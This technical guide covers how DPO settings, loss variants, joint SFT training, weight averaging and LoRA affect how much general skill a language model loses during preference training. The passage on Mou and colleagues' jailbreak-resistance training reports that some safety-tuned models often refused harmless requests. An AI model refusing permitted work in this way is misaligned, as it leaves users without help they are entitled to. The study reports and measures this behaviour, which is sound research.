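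In the RLHF objective, beta sets the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Each value of beta has its own best model, so in theory beta determines how far the trained model ends up from the reference. But DPO training rarely reaches that best model, so the final distance also depends on the learning rate and on when training stops.

A simplified case shows how these settings interact. Suppose a model trains on a single pair by plain gradient descent, and ‖g⁺ − g⁻‖² stays constant. Let T be the learning rate times the number of updates times that constant. Each update raises the reward margin m (not multiplied by beta) in proportion to βσ(−βm), and adding up many small updates gives

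$$\beta m+e^{\beta m}-1=\beta^2T$$

The table shows the margin m for two values of beta.

| Amount of training (T) | Margin with beta 0.1 | Margin with beta 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.9 | 4.4 |
| 4,000 | 36 | 14 |
| 40,000 | 60 | 18 |

A higher beta moves the model further in a short run, because beta also multiplies the gradient, but keeps it closer to its starting point in a long run, because each preference pair's weight shrinks sooner. Neither a high nor a low beta stops the margin from growing. Adam's rescaling of the gradients partly cancels both effects, so beta is an even less reliable guide to how far the model will move.

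In this simplified case, doubling the learning rate has the same effect as doubling the number of updates. In real training the two differ, because large steps can overshoot, while extra passes over a small dataset encourage memorisation. Learning rates for LoRA are usually much higher than those for full fine-tuning, so a value chosen for one usually does not suit the other.

In Yuan's runs on company filings, with beta fixed at 0.5, the per-token margin multiplied by beta passed 1 after 24 to 30 updates and averaged 6.7 after 180.

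Early stopping ends a run when some measure stops improving. Together AI, which offers fine-tuning as a service, lets customers stop a DPO run automatically when the validation loss levels off. This loss is computed on held-out preference pairs, so it can show that a model is memorising its training pairs, but not that it is losing general skills such as French. In Yuan's study, the margin on held-out pairs was within 2% of the margin on training pairs, although accuracy on an unrelated task had fallen by 30 points.

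It is safer to save a checkpoint (a copy of the model) at regular intervals and run the retention tests on each. Together AI also reports the KL divergence from the reference model and separate log-probabilities for the chosen and rejected responses. Likelihood displacement is visible in these separate log-probabilities but not in the loss.

### What sweeps of beta have found

In *The Viscosity of Logic*, Pollanen (2026) trained Mistral-7B, LLaMA-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-7B with 13 values of beta between 0.0005 and 0.1. Every run in the main sweep started from the original base model and lasted 200 LoRA updates. Pollanen tested the models with 14 short probes, each comparing the average log-probability per token of a correct and an incorrect answer. A positive score means the model favours the correct answer. The table shows some of the results for Mistral.

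| Beta | Logic | Arithmetic | Format | Negation | Final DPO margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | −0.40 | 2.81 | 4.44 | 4.25 | 1.4 |
| 0.001 | −0.65 | 2.34 | −0.62 | 3.59 | 3.1 |
| 0.008 | 0.16 | 2.67 | −1.11 | 3.61 | 7.3 |
| 0.012 | 0.15 | 2.72 | −1.09 | 3.67 | 4.5 |
| 0.020 | −0.02 | 2.67 | −1.17 | 3.17 | 5.0 |
| 0.100 | −0.38 | 2.47 | −1.24 | 2.02 | 8.3 |

The effect of beta varied widely by skill. Arithmetic hardly changed, format scores dropped between the two lowest values of beta, and negation declined mainly at the high values. The logic score was positive only around 0.01, and even there a different seed could make it negative. It is an average of only three probes, which at a beta of 0.01 scored 2.38, −0.62 and −1.62, for an average of 0.04.

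Across the 13 LLaMA runs, the final margin and the logic score had a correlation of −0.91, so a team that chose the finished model with the largest margin would probably have picked one of the worst at logic. In the Mistral runs, the margin had a weak positive correlation with logic (0.27) but negative correlations with format (−0.70) and negation (−0.64). *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also cites earlier work in which larger margins did not necessarily mean better performance.

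These correlations come from one run per setting. Pollanen also gives no scores from before DPO, so the sweep does not show how much any model forgot. It is also unclear which runs moved the model furthest from the reference model. Pollanen treats a higher beta as stronger training, the reverse of the usual reading, and the simplified case above shows that this can be right for a short run. The reported margins don't resolve this, because Pollanen does not state whether they are multiplied by beta. If they are, the underlying margin fell from 2,800 at the lowest beta to 83 at the highest, but if they are not, it rose from 1.4 to 8.3.

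In another experiment, Pollanen trained Mistral for 200 updates at a beta of 0.02 and then 200 at 0.01. Over five seeds, the average logic score was −0.12, compared with 0.29 for models trained only for the 200 updates at 0.01, and format scores were also lower. Pollanen concludes that a period of training at a higher beta does lasting damage, but the lower-scoring models had also trained for twice as long. Separating the two causes would require a run of 400 updates at 0.01. *Capability Traps in DPO*, apparently a later version of this work, lists mathematics and formatting as the skills with lasting damage and does not mention logic.

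Other sweeps do not point to one best value of beta. Kim and colleagues found that a higher beta generally improved retention. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) varied beta for its own version of DPO and found that TruthfulQA scores clearly fell as beta rose, while AlpacaEval 2 scores peaked at a beta of 0.3. These findings may be compatible, because DPO often raises TruthfulQA scores, so a lower score at a high beta could reflect a smaller gain rather than a lost skill.

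### Adding a retention term

A retention term is an SFT loss on the chosen response, which training adds to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma(\beta m)-\frac{\lambda}{|y^+|}\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)$$

Researchers often call this combination regularised preference optimisation (RPO). It is meant to prevent likelihood displacement, and it still needs preference pairs and a reference model.

Whether it succeeds depends on λ. To a first approximation, an update on one pair does not lower the probability of the chosen response if

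$$\frac{\lambda}{|y^+|}\ge\beta w\left(\frac{g^+\!\cdot g^-}{\|g^+\|^2}-1\right),\qquad w=\sigma(-\beta m)$$

Suppose the fraction on the right is 1.2, beta is 0.1 and the chosen response has 200 tokens. At the start of training the pair's weight w is 0.5, so λ must be at least 2. Once w has fallen to 0.05, a λ of 0.2 is enough. A weak retention term may therefore let the chosen response's probability fall early in training and hold it steady only later.

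The best-known evidence for the term is an ablation (a comparison with one component removed) in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, a 2024 paper by Pang and colleagues. They trained a Llama 2 model on its own correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems, and it improved much less without the term. This result shows that the term helps with the skill in the training data, but not whether other skills survive.

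A retention term on specialised responses does not protect unrelated skills, because it only keeps those responses probable. Yuan's models were trained with one and still lost 30 points. A large λ also makes training more like supervised fine-tuning on specialised data, which caused more forgetting than DPO in Thede and colleagues' experiments. If the mixture includes general pairs, the term also keeps their chosen responses probable, and so works as a form of replay on those pairs.

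Several newer losses try to control displacement in other ways. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) argues that the retention term has its own weaknesses and proposes Bounded-DPO, which guarantees a minimum probability for the chosen response and reduces the influence of the rejected one. *C2-DPO* (Asadi et al., 2026) limits how much probability can move between the two responses. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* proposes SquaredPO, which also resists displacement, but its reported performance is only competitive with DPO's.

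### Correcting for length

A difference in length alone can raise the ordinary DPO margin, because it sums log-probabilities over tokens. Length-normalised DPO uses averages instead:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta(r^+-r^-)\big)$$

Here r⁺ and r⁻ are again the average changes per token in the log-probabilities of the two responses, relative to the reference model. In the earlier example, where every token in both responses lost the same amount of log-probability, the ordinary margin rose to 5. The normalised margin stays at zero, so the loss no longer rewards this change. But both responses have still become less probable, and length normalisation does not prevent that.

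Beta is also on a different scale in this loss. If both responses have 200 tokens, a normalised beta of 0.5 is equivalent to an ordinary beta of 0.0025, and matching an ordinary beta of 0.1 requires a normalised beta of 20. Reusing an ordinary beta without converting it can greatly weaken the restraint on the model.

Xiao and colleagues' method, POET, instead removes the length difference from the data by cutting the longer response in each pair to the length of the shorter one. It raised a Mistral-7B model's length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score from 12.9 with ordinary DPO to 24.7, and they also report overall improvements on other tasks. POET adds no setting, so it had nothing extra to tune in the comparison. Mathematics needs care, though, because the cut could remove the final answer from a correct solution.

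SimPO also averages over tokens, but it drops the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y^+|}\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y^-|}\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)-\gamma\right)$$

The setting γ is a target for the gap between the two terms. SimPO saves memory and, unlike DPO, gives less weight from the start of training to pairs the model already ranks correctly. However, its loss doesn't include the starting model, so only the learning rate, the data and the length of the run limit how far the model moves from it.

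### IPO, KTO and ORPO

IPO addresses DPO's tendency to enlarge the margin without limit. It replaces the logistic loss with a squared one:

$$\mathcal{L}=\left(m-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

With beta at 0.1, the IPO loss is lowest at a margin of exactly 5, so training pulls a pair that has reached 18 back toward 5. Beta therefore sets the target margin for each pair, but it does not fix the two probabilities. The chosen response could lose 30 units of log-probability and the rejected one 35, and the loss would still be at its minimum. The target also does not constrain the model on other prompts.

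KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation) is meant for feedback that does not come in pairs, such as a thumbs up or down on a single answer. Let s be log(π_θ/π_ref) for the response. The loss for one example is

$$\lambda_+\big[1-\sigma(\beta(s-z))\big]\ \text{if good},\qquad \lambda_-\big[1-\sigma(\beta(z-s))\big]\ \text{if bad}$$

where z is an estimate of the model's current KL divergence from the reference, and λ₊ and λ₋ set the weights of good and bad examples. KTO judges a good response on its own, so pushing down some bad response cannot make up for a fall in the good one. But z is only a point of comparison. The training does not try to reduce it, so it does not work as a penalty for drifting away.

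ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) combines supervised fine-tuning and preference training in one stage:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\bar p^{\,+}-\lambda\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{\bar p^{\,+}}{1-\bar p^{\,+}}-\log\frac{\bar p^{\,-}}{1-\bar p^{\,-}}\right)$$

Here p̄ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities in a response. The term on the left is an SFT loss, which helps keep the chosen response probable, much as a retention term does. ORPO needs no reference model, but it doesn't directly limit drift.

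The table compares the requirements and limits of these losses.

| Loss | Reference model? | Pairs? | Fault of DPO it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with a retention term | Yes | Yes | Chosen responses can lose probability | Skills outside the training responses |
| Length-normalised DPO | Yes | Yes | Length alone can increase the margin | Displacement and unrelated skills |
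| SimPO | No | Yes | Effects of length, and the cost of a reference model | Any pull towards the starting model |
| IPO | Yes | Yes | The margin can grow without limit | Displacement and unrelated skills |
| KTO | Yes | No | Single ratings are unusable | Drift on other prompts |
| ORPO | No | Yes | Separate SFT stage and reference model | Any pull towards the starting model |

### Does changing the loss help?

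The broadest comparison suggests that changing the loss function usually does not help much. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen2.5 models to solve GSM8K problems, using the same code and starting models for every loss. The preference pairs came from the models' own solutions. The table shows changes in percentage points from the starting model. The general average covers ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag and WinoGrande.

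| Method | GSM8K, 1.5 billion parameters | General average, 1.5 billion | GSM8K, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | +23.2 | −0.22 | +0.6 |
| DPO | +17.9 | −0.06 | +8.0 |
| IPO | +21.1 | −0.04 | +5.5 |
| KTO | +20.0 | +0.14 | +4.4 |
| SimPO | +7.5 | −0.29 | +10.0 |

The general scores hardly changed with any method. For the 7-billion-parameter models, the average general scores differed by no more than 0.71 points between methods. Plain DPO lowered the scores so little that a different loss function could not have preserved much more. But training was light (about 150 updates at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶), and all three general tests use multiple-choice questions in English. The methods might still differ in their effects on coding, translation or instruction following, or after heavier training.

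Li also trained the smaller model five times with each of 20 losses, including DPO. None beat DPO significantly on GSM8K after a correction for multiple comparisons, and SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points. Li concludes that practitioners can safely use plain DPO. But the absence of a significant difference does not show that two losses are equally good. DPO's own scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across the five runs. With that much variation in both groups, a difference would have to be seven or eight points for the corrected test to have an 80% chance of detecting it, not one point as Li states. A software fault also gave many runs the same data order regardless of seed, so the five runs may not capture all the natural variation.

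ORPO and DPOP had the highest averages, about four points above DPO. Both include a term that helps keep the chosen response probable: ORPO has a supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss, and DPOP has a penalty that applies when the response's probability falls below its reference value. SFT alone also beat DPO by about five points at this model size. The SFT loss could explain ORPO's lead, but these scores measure the trained skill, not retention of general skills.

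Li also did not give every loss suitable settings. Li describes using each variant's published defaults, but lists the same learning rate and a beta of 0.1 for DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO. This matters most for SimPO, whose original experiments used a beta of 2 or more. With a beta of 0.1 and Li's γ of 0.5, SimPO reaches its target only when the average log-probability per token is 5 higher for the chosen response than for the rejected one, which makes the chosen tokens about 148 times as probable on a geometric average. SimPO's poor result for the smaller model may therefore reflect the settings as much as the loss. Yet SimPO had the best GSM8K score for the larger model with the same settings, so a ranking from a small model may not hold for a bigger one.

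*PORT* (2024) searched extensively for good settings for each method, and DPO still scored higher on GSM8K (58.9) than the variants IPO (56.4), ORPO (55.4) and KTO (54.6). Tuning each method separately makes this a fairer comparison of gains on the target task, but it does not measure retention either.

Some studies do favour a variant. *Rethinking DPO* reports that Bounded-DPO consistently beat the other methods it tested across datasets and model sizes, and Asadi and colleagues report improvements over DPO on several models. In both cases, the researchers were evaluating a method they had proposed, so they had more reason to tune their own loss than its rivals. They also mainly claim better overall performance, not less forgetting at the same target gain. Xiao and colleagues' results on other tasks are closer to evidence of retention, but POET changes the responses the model trains on as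 well as the influence of length.

The more direct evidence on forgetting is inconsistent. SimPO caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiment, but almost none in Li's. In *Style-Debiased DPO*, most full-length runs lost similar amounts of general skill whatever loss function they used. A convincing test would give every loss function the same number of trial runs and compare how much general skill the models keep at the same gain on the target task.

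### A worked choice for a small dataset

Suppose a company has 200 specialised preference pairs and has added 200 general ones to protect the skills on its list. It wants to train a seven-billion-parameter model with LoRA and still needs a 60% win rate with no skill falling by more than one point. Li's recipe for a model of this size is a reasonable starting point because it produced a clear gain on the target task and Li also measured general skills.

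| Setting | Starting value |
|---|---|
| Loss | Plain DPO |
| Beta | 0.1 |
| LoRA | Rank 16, alpha 32, on all linear layers |
| Learning rate | 10⁻⁶, with a warm-up over the first 10% of updates and then a cosine decline |
| Batch size | 8 pairs |
| Length of training | 3 passes, or 150 updates |

Yuan's recipe for 549 pairs also used LoRA, but with a learning rate 50 times higher, and led to the 30-point loss. The two studies differ in too many ways to blame the learning rate alone, but the recipe with the lower learning rate is safer to try first.

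The company should vary the number of updates first, because it can do so without another training run. It saves checkpoints after 50, 100 and 150 updates and tests each one. If one meets both requirements, the company can stop looking for better settings and confirm the result with the final test questions. Otherwise, it can use the results to decide what to change next.

| Result | Next change |
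|---|---|
| The win rate is too low and no skill has fallen too far | Triple the learning rate |
| The win rate is high enough only after a skill has fallen too far | Try a beta of 0.3 and compare checkpoints with the same win rate |
| Chosen responses lose probability and the model's own specialised answers get worse | Add a retention term |
| Answers get longer without getting better | Try length-normalised DPO, with beta multiplied by the typical response length |
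| Chosen responses stay probable but an unrelated skill declines | Add general data for that skill before trying another loss |

The company should make one change at a time and keep the pairs the same unless the change is to the data. For instance, if it adds a retention term and more French examples together, it won't know which helped.

The improvement from a new loss function also has to be larger than the ordinary variation between runs. Suppose three runs of plain DPO reach a 60% win rate, and their coding scores fall by 1.5, 1.8 and 2.1 points. If three runs with a retention term reach the same win rate and their coding scores fall by 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 points, the company has good reason to keep the term, provided that it spent as much effort on tuning plain DPO. If the scores with the term fell by 1.2, 1.7 and 2.0 points instead, the difference could easily be due to chance, and the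 company should keep the simpler loss function.

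## Ordering the training stages, averaging weights and limiting which weights change

A team that has settled on its data and loss function can still reduce forgetting by changing how it trains. Whatever the dataset, it can combine supervised fine-tuning and DPO in one stage, average the trained weights with the original ones, or limit which weights can change.

### Training in stages or jointly

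Developers usually run supervised fine-tuning first and DPO second. *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning* (Fernando, Shen and colleagues, 2024) argues that the second stage gradually undoes the first, because each stage minimises only its own loss. The reference model doesn't prevent this, because the preference data usually differ from the supervised fine-tuning data.

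This seems to conflict with Thede and colleagues' finding that DPO after supervised fine-tuning restores some skills, but the two teams use different baselines. Fernando and colleagues test whether the model keeps what supervised fine-tuning taught it, whereas Thede and colleagues compare the final model with the one from before both stages. If supervised fine-tuning damaged a skill, partly undoing that stage could bring the skill back.

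To state the problem exactly, Fernando and colleagues combine the two losses:

$$f_\lambda(\theta)=\lambda f_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)+(1-\lambda)f_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)$$

Here λ is the weight of DPO, between 0 and 1. They prove that for some datasets, though not necessarily all, training in sequence keeps this combined loss above its minimum by an amount that never shrinks to zero, no matter how long each stage lasts or what value λ has. Intuitively, the second stage doesn't train on the first loss, so if it runs for long, nothing keeps the model's weights near values that suit both losses. The theorem is for DPO followed by supervised fine-tuning, the reverse of the usual order, and for a simplified model that matches a real one only when training changes just the output layer.

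Their first remedy, ALRIGHT, chooses a loss at random before each update, picking DPO with probability λ and supervised fine-tuning otherwise. It then draws a batch from the matching dataset and updates the weights with that loss alone. On average, the updates follow the gradient of the combined loss. In the simplified model, the remaining gap after T updates is at most proportional to log T/√T, so going from 1,000 to 100,000 updates cuts this bound to about a sixth.

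MAXRIGHT, the second remedy, instead trains on whichever loss is further from its best value. It draws a batch from each dataset, computes

$$\lambda\,(f_{\text{DPO}}-f^*_{\text{DPO}})\qquad\text{and}\qquad(1-\lambda)\,(f_{\text{SFT}}-f^*_{\text{SFT}})$$

and updates the weights with the loss that has the larger gap. The starred values are the lowest losses that separate runs on each dataset reached. Suppose λ is 0.5, the DPO loss is 0.50 against a best value of 0.30, and the SFT loss is 1.60 against a best value of 1.20. The gaps are 0.10 and 0.20, so the next update uses the SFT loss. To save time, a cheaper version computes both losses only every ten updates and relies on the latest known values in between.

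The main experiment trained Llama-3-8B with LoRA on 24,000 demonstrations written by GPT-4 and 6,000 pairs from HH-RLHF. The sequential runs divided four passes between supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and the joint runs used matching values of λ. For the win rate, GPT-4 Turbo compared each model's answers with the chosen responses in the preference data.

| Method | MMLU: 3 SFT, 1 DPO | 2 and 2 | 1 and 3 | Win rate: 3 SFT, 1 DPO | 2 and 2 | 1 and 3 |
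|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In sequence | 73.2 | 72.8 | 72.7 | 57.2 | 65.6 | 59.4 |
| Both losses in every update | 73.5 | 73.4 | 72.3 | 81.9 | 84.2 | 88.4 |
| ALRIGHT | 74.7 | 72.7 | 75.5 | 88.3 | 85.8 | 87.3 |
| MAXRIGHT | 72.4 | 73.4 | 74.2 | 86.6 | 86.1 | 83.8 |

Joint training raised the win rate by 19 to 31 points. Fernando and colleagues also describe their methods as consistently better on MMLU, but in the table ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT each scored below sequential training in one column. The win rates seem to reflect the kind of answer that supervised fine-tuning taught. When asked what goes in a tackle box, a sequentially trained model replied "Lures for fish. And stuff", while the jointly trained models gave full lists. A judge that favours long answers would widen the gap in win rates. The joint runs could also stop once they reached a good combination of losses, but the sequential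 runs had no such rule.

Using both losses in every update took up to 58% more time than sequential training, because the computer has to handle two calculations at once. ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT took about as long as sequential training, but MAXRIGHT also needs the separate runs that find the best values. Every version of DPO in this experiment needs a reference model, which came from supervised fine-tuning.

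A firm without the original fine-tuning data can still use ALRIGHT with the demonstrations it has collected for replay. λ then sets the mixture ratio by number of updates. *Marco-o1 v2* (2025) similarly adds a weighted SFT loss during DPO. Its researchers had found that forgetting between the stages contributed to long but formulaic reasoning.

### Averaging the weights before and after training

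After training, a team can mix the old and new models directly. If θ₀ stands for the weights before preference training and θ₁ for the weights after it, the averaged model has the weights

$$\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_1=\theta_0+\alpha\,(\theta_1-\theta_0)$$

The coefficient α ranges from 0 (the old model) to 1 (the new one), and each weight moves that fraction of the way from its old value to its new one. This produces a single model of the same size, so it takes no more compute to run. The method needs two models with the same architecture, and it works best when one started as a copy of the other, because the weights of independently trained models don't correspond.

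Averaging is useful if, at first, the old skills decline slowly and the target behaviour improves quickly. Suppose the damage to a skill grows with the square of the distance moved, and the shortfall on the target shrinks with the square of the distance left. At α = 0.5, the model has 25% of the damage (0.5²) and 75% of the gain (1 − 0.5²). If both changed linearly instead, the halfway model would have half the damage and half the gain.

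Lin and colleagues gave the method its early support in 2023. They fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B on conversations and then trained it for helpfulness and harmlessness by repeatedly sampling several responses to each prompt and fine-tuning on the one with the highest reward. They compared averaging with these alternatives:

- stopping early
- penalising changes to the weights
- training with LoRA
- penalising changes to the model's output probabilities (knowledge distillation)
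- averaging the weights repeatedly during training.

Each method has a setting that trades reward against retained skill, and varying it traces a curve of one against the other. The curve for simple averaging lay above nearly all the others on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and translation. Simple averaging also beat replaying pretraining text on two of three benchmarks, even when the team replayed up to four times as much text as it used for RLHF. The replayed text was only about 0.01% of the original pretraining data, which probably explains why replay did not do better.

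Lin and colleagues explain the result with a simplified model of classification. Two models may rely on different clues, each of which sometimes fails, and their average can use both sets. Averaging helps most when the two tasks need similar clues. A language model's lower layers, which process the text first, probably hold information that many tasks share, such as word meanings. Averaging only those layers improved both the reward and the benchmark scores, which fits the explanation but doesn't prove it.

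The team then gave different layers different coefficients. The method splits the model into K consecutive parts, and part i gets the weights

$$\theta^{(i)}=(1-\alpha_i)\,\theta_0^{(i)}+\alpha_i\,\theta_1^{(i)}$$

It searches for the values α₁ to α_K that give the highest reward without increasing the overall loss of skill. This worked better than using a single coefficient, including in tests with DPO and with Mistral-7B. But the search takes much more computation as K grows. With three parts and five possible values for each, there are 125 models to test. Lin and colleagues also found that an existing method that tunes the coefficients for one task did not prevent forgetting on others.

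### Choosing the coefficient

To choose a single coefficient, a team saves the weights from before and after training. It builds averaged models at perhaps five values of α and runs the target and retention tests on each, using validation questions. It rejects every model that breaks a limit and picks the remaining model with the best target score. It then tests that model on the questions reserved for the final check.

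Suppose the company from the earlier examples still wants a 60% win rate with no skill falling by more than one point. These invented results show how many percentage points each skill changed.

| α | Win rate | Mathematics | Coding | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.25 | 56% | +0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| 0.5 | 61% | 0.0 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| 0.75 | 64% | −0.1 | −0.9 | −1.9 |
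| 1 | 66% | −0.4 | −1.6 | −3.0 |

Only α = 0.5 meets both requirements. At 0.75, the French score has fallen too far, even though the average drop is just under one point. The company could try 0.55 next, but the change in the French score would probably be too small for its tests to detect. It would be more useful to compare the averaged model with saved checkpoints from the same run. If a checkpoint has a 61% win rate and its French score is at least as high, averaging has no advantage over stopping early.

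### Limiting the update with LoRA

In LoRA, the adapter for a weight matrix W₀ is the scaled product of two thin matrices:

$$W=W_0+\frac{a}{r}\,BA$$

If W₀ is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, then A is r × 4,096 and B is 4,096 × r. Here r is the rank, and a is a scaling setting that software usually calls alpha. At rank 16, the team trains about 131,000 numbers for this matrix instead of 16.8 million.

The rank limits how many independent directions the change can have. For an input at right angles to all r rows of A, the matrix gives the same output as before. But the rank doesn't limit the size of the change, because the numbers in A and B can grow. A low-rank update with a high learning rate can still do a lot of damage.

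A team can also restrict LoRA to certain layers, or to certain matrices within each layer. The other matrices keep their weights, although their inputs may change if an earlier layer has an adapter. *GAIN* (2026) trained GPT-2 Large on text from new domains and measured how much worse it then predicted other text. With adapters on one attention matrix per layer, forgetting was 12.2% at rank 1, 11.7% at rank 8 and 13.3% at rank 16. With adapters on all four attention projections, it rose to 21.6% at rank 8 and 27.4% at rank 16. The number of adapted matrices mattered much more than the rank here, but GPT-2 is an old model and this was not preference training.

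*Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) adds a penalty to LoRA that discourages changes to the weights estimated to matter most for earlier skills. This reduced forgetting by about four percentage points compared with plain LoRA. Stronger penalties protected earlier skills better but slowed or reduced learning. The estimate requires a sample of data for the earlier skills, and a broader sample gave better protection.

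### A better trade-off is still a trade-off

Thede and colleagues tested weight averaging and LoRA on models with 8 to 14 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Their main experiments used supervised fine-tuning on legal data because it had caused the most forgetting. They measured retention as the average change across CapTrack's tests, and compared each model's legal performance with that of the ordinary fine-tuned version.

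The researchers averaged the weights with TIES, which keeps only the largest changes to the weights (here, the largest tenth). As they increased the fine-tuned model's share of the average, legal performance rose and general skills declined. Raising the LoRA rank had the same effect. In further tests on Llama-3.1-8B, they tried simple averaging, other TIES settings and DARE, which drops changes at random. They also varied LoRA's learning rate between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵. The shape of the trade-off curve varied with the averaging method, but in every case, keeping more general skills meant losing some legal performance.

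This result is consistent with Lin and colleagues' because the two papers asked different questions. Lin and colleagues asked which method loses the least skill at a given reward, while Thede and colleagues asked whether any setting avoids the loss without reducing the gain. A method can lose the least skill at every reward and still have no such setting. For a team with fixed limits, losing less may be enough. If ordinary training loses two points at the required win rate and averaging loses 0.8, averaging could bring the loss within the team's limit.

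In the legal experiments, ordinary supervised fine-tuning improved the LegalBench score by 9.6% for Llama-3.1-8B, but by only 1.5% for Gemma-3-12B and 1.2% for Qwen3-14B. The Llama results are more informative because the other two models had little legal improvement to trade off against general skills.

Other studies of averaging conflict with each other. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) averaged pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions. This restored calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy), and accuracy stayed the same or improved. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025), by contrast, researchers were surprised that merging two models did not reduce forgetting at all. A team can't assume that averaging will work for its own model, but it can test this with little compute.

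### Tests on models trained with DPO

Evidence from models trained with DPO is more limited. Thede and colleagues averaged a DPO-trained Llama-3.1-8B with its starting model and found the same trade-off as for supervised fine-tuning. They also tried three ways of averaging when DPO followed supervised fine-tuning. The most promising was to average the fine-tuned model with the original and then run DPO on the result. This recovered some legal performance and kept part of the benefit of averaging, but did not remove the trade-off.

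Developers also use averaging in practice. Lecorvé, Charlet and colleagues (2026), in *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models*, taught Qwen3 models Wolof, a language spoken mainly in Senegal. They used supervised fine-tuning and then ran DPO on 233,804 general pairs, none of them in Wolof, to strengthen ordinary assistant behaviour. After supervised fine-tuning alone, the best average gave the original model a weight of 0.4 and the fine-tuned one 0.6. After DPO, they gave the original (θ₀), fine-tuned (θ_S) and DPO-trained (θ_D) models a third each:

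$$\frac{\theta_0+\theta_S+\theta_D}{3}=\theta_0+\frac23(\theta_S-\theta_0)+\frac13(\theta_D-\theta_S)$$

Weighting the models equally keeps two thirds of the change from supervised fine-tuning but only one third of the change from DPO. The researchers updated all the model weights because they consider LoRA less suited to adding a language.

The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) likewise reports that simple averaging worked best for a Polish model. The developers gave equal weight to three checkpoints from one run of DPOP, a variant of DPO. They judged the result on Polish benchmarks, so it is evidence of better target performance but not of better retention of other skills.

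DPO's weight changes may also be easier to combine than those from supervised fine-tuning. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trained separate GPT-2 Medium models for helpfulness and harmlessness and added their changes together. The scores on the two tasks fell by 0.027 and 0.026 with DPO, and by 0.110 and 0.102 with supervised fine-tuning. Neither task tests general skills, though.

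Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) provide the most useful comparison for LoRA in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*. They used DPO to make three models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. They trained on 4,000 safety examples, and in one version they added 12,000 general pairs from HH-RLHF. In the table, "attacks" is the average success rate on three sets of harmful prompts, so lower is better.

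| Model and training | Attacks | MMLU | MATH-500 | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before | 37.0 | 70.4 | 71.2 | 80.9 |
| All weights, safety data | 6.7 | 70.0 | 66.4 | 80.6 |
| All weights, general data added | 17.4 | 70.5 | 69.2 | 82.6 |
| LoRA, safety data | 20.1 | 70.2 | 71.6 | 81.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before | 17.9 | 54.5 | 45.8 | 68.6 |
| All weights, safety data | 3.7 | 11.8 | 45.8 | 67.4 |
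| All weights, general data added | 16.6 | 55.0 | 47.4 | 64.5 |
| LoRA, safety data | 9.8 | 54.4 | 46.2 | 67.8 |
| Mistral-7B, before | 53.5 | 56.8 | 10.0 | 40.2 |
| All weights, safety data | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 21.7 |
| All weights, general data added | 17.3 | 53.0 | 11.4 | 38.7 |
| LoRA, safety data | 27.9 | 55.1 | 11.8 | 38.5 |

With LoRA, no skill in the table fell by more than 1.8 points, but the models gained only about half as much safety as with full training. Adding general data also protected most skills. Qwen and Mistral resisted attacks better with added data than with LoRA, but Llama resisted them less well, so neither remedy was clearly superior. Llama's drop to 11.8% on MMLU probably reflects a hidden skill rather than lost knowledge, because guessing would give 25% on four-option questions. Mou and colleagues found that such models often refused harmless requests.

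The table gives only one setting for each method, so full training with a lower learning rate might have matched LoRA. The supervised fine-tuning results are stronger evidence that LoRA can improve the trade-off itself. On Qwen, LoRA achieved 91% of full fine-tuning's reduction in attacks, and the model's MATH-500 score fell by 1.0 point instead of 10.8. LoRA doesn't always produce a smaller target gain, either. The survey *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) cites work in which LoRA matched full training in reinforcement learning, even at very low ranks.

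It is less clear why LoRA would protect skills. Mou and colleagues attribute the protection to safety updates being largely at right angles to the main directions of the original weights. *GAIN* attributes LoRA's forgetting to changes outside the directions the original model used. These explanations nearly contradict each other, so a team should rely on its retention tests rather than the geometry of the update.

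### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Extra cost | Data from earlier training | Usable after training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint SFT and DPO | Little with ALRIGHT; extra runs for MAXRIGHT | SFT data or a substitute | No, it needs a new run |
| Weight averaging | No training, but a full set of tests for each coefficient | None | Yes, if the team kept the old weights |
| LoRA | Less memory than full training, but a new run for each rank or choice of layers | None | No, it needs a new run |

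Averaging weights is usually the first remedy to try on a finished model, because it needs only validation questions and the weights from before and after fine-tuning. It can't replace general data when the change needed to improve the target skill also harms another. In that case, joint training with suitable demonstrations at least provides a training signal for keeping that other skill while the model learns.

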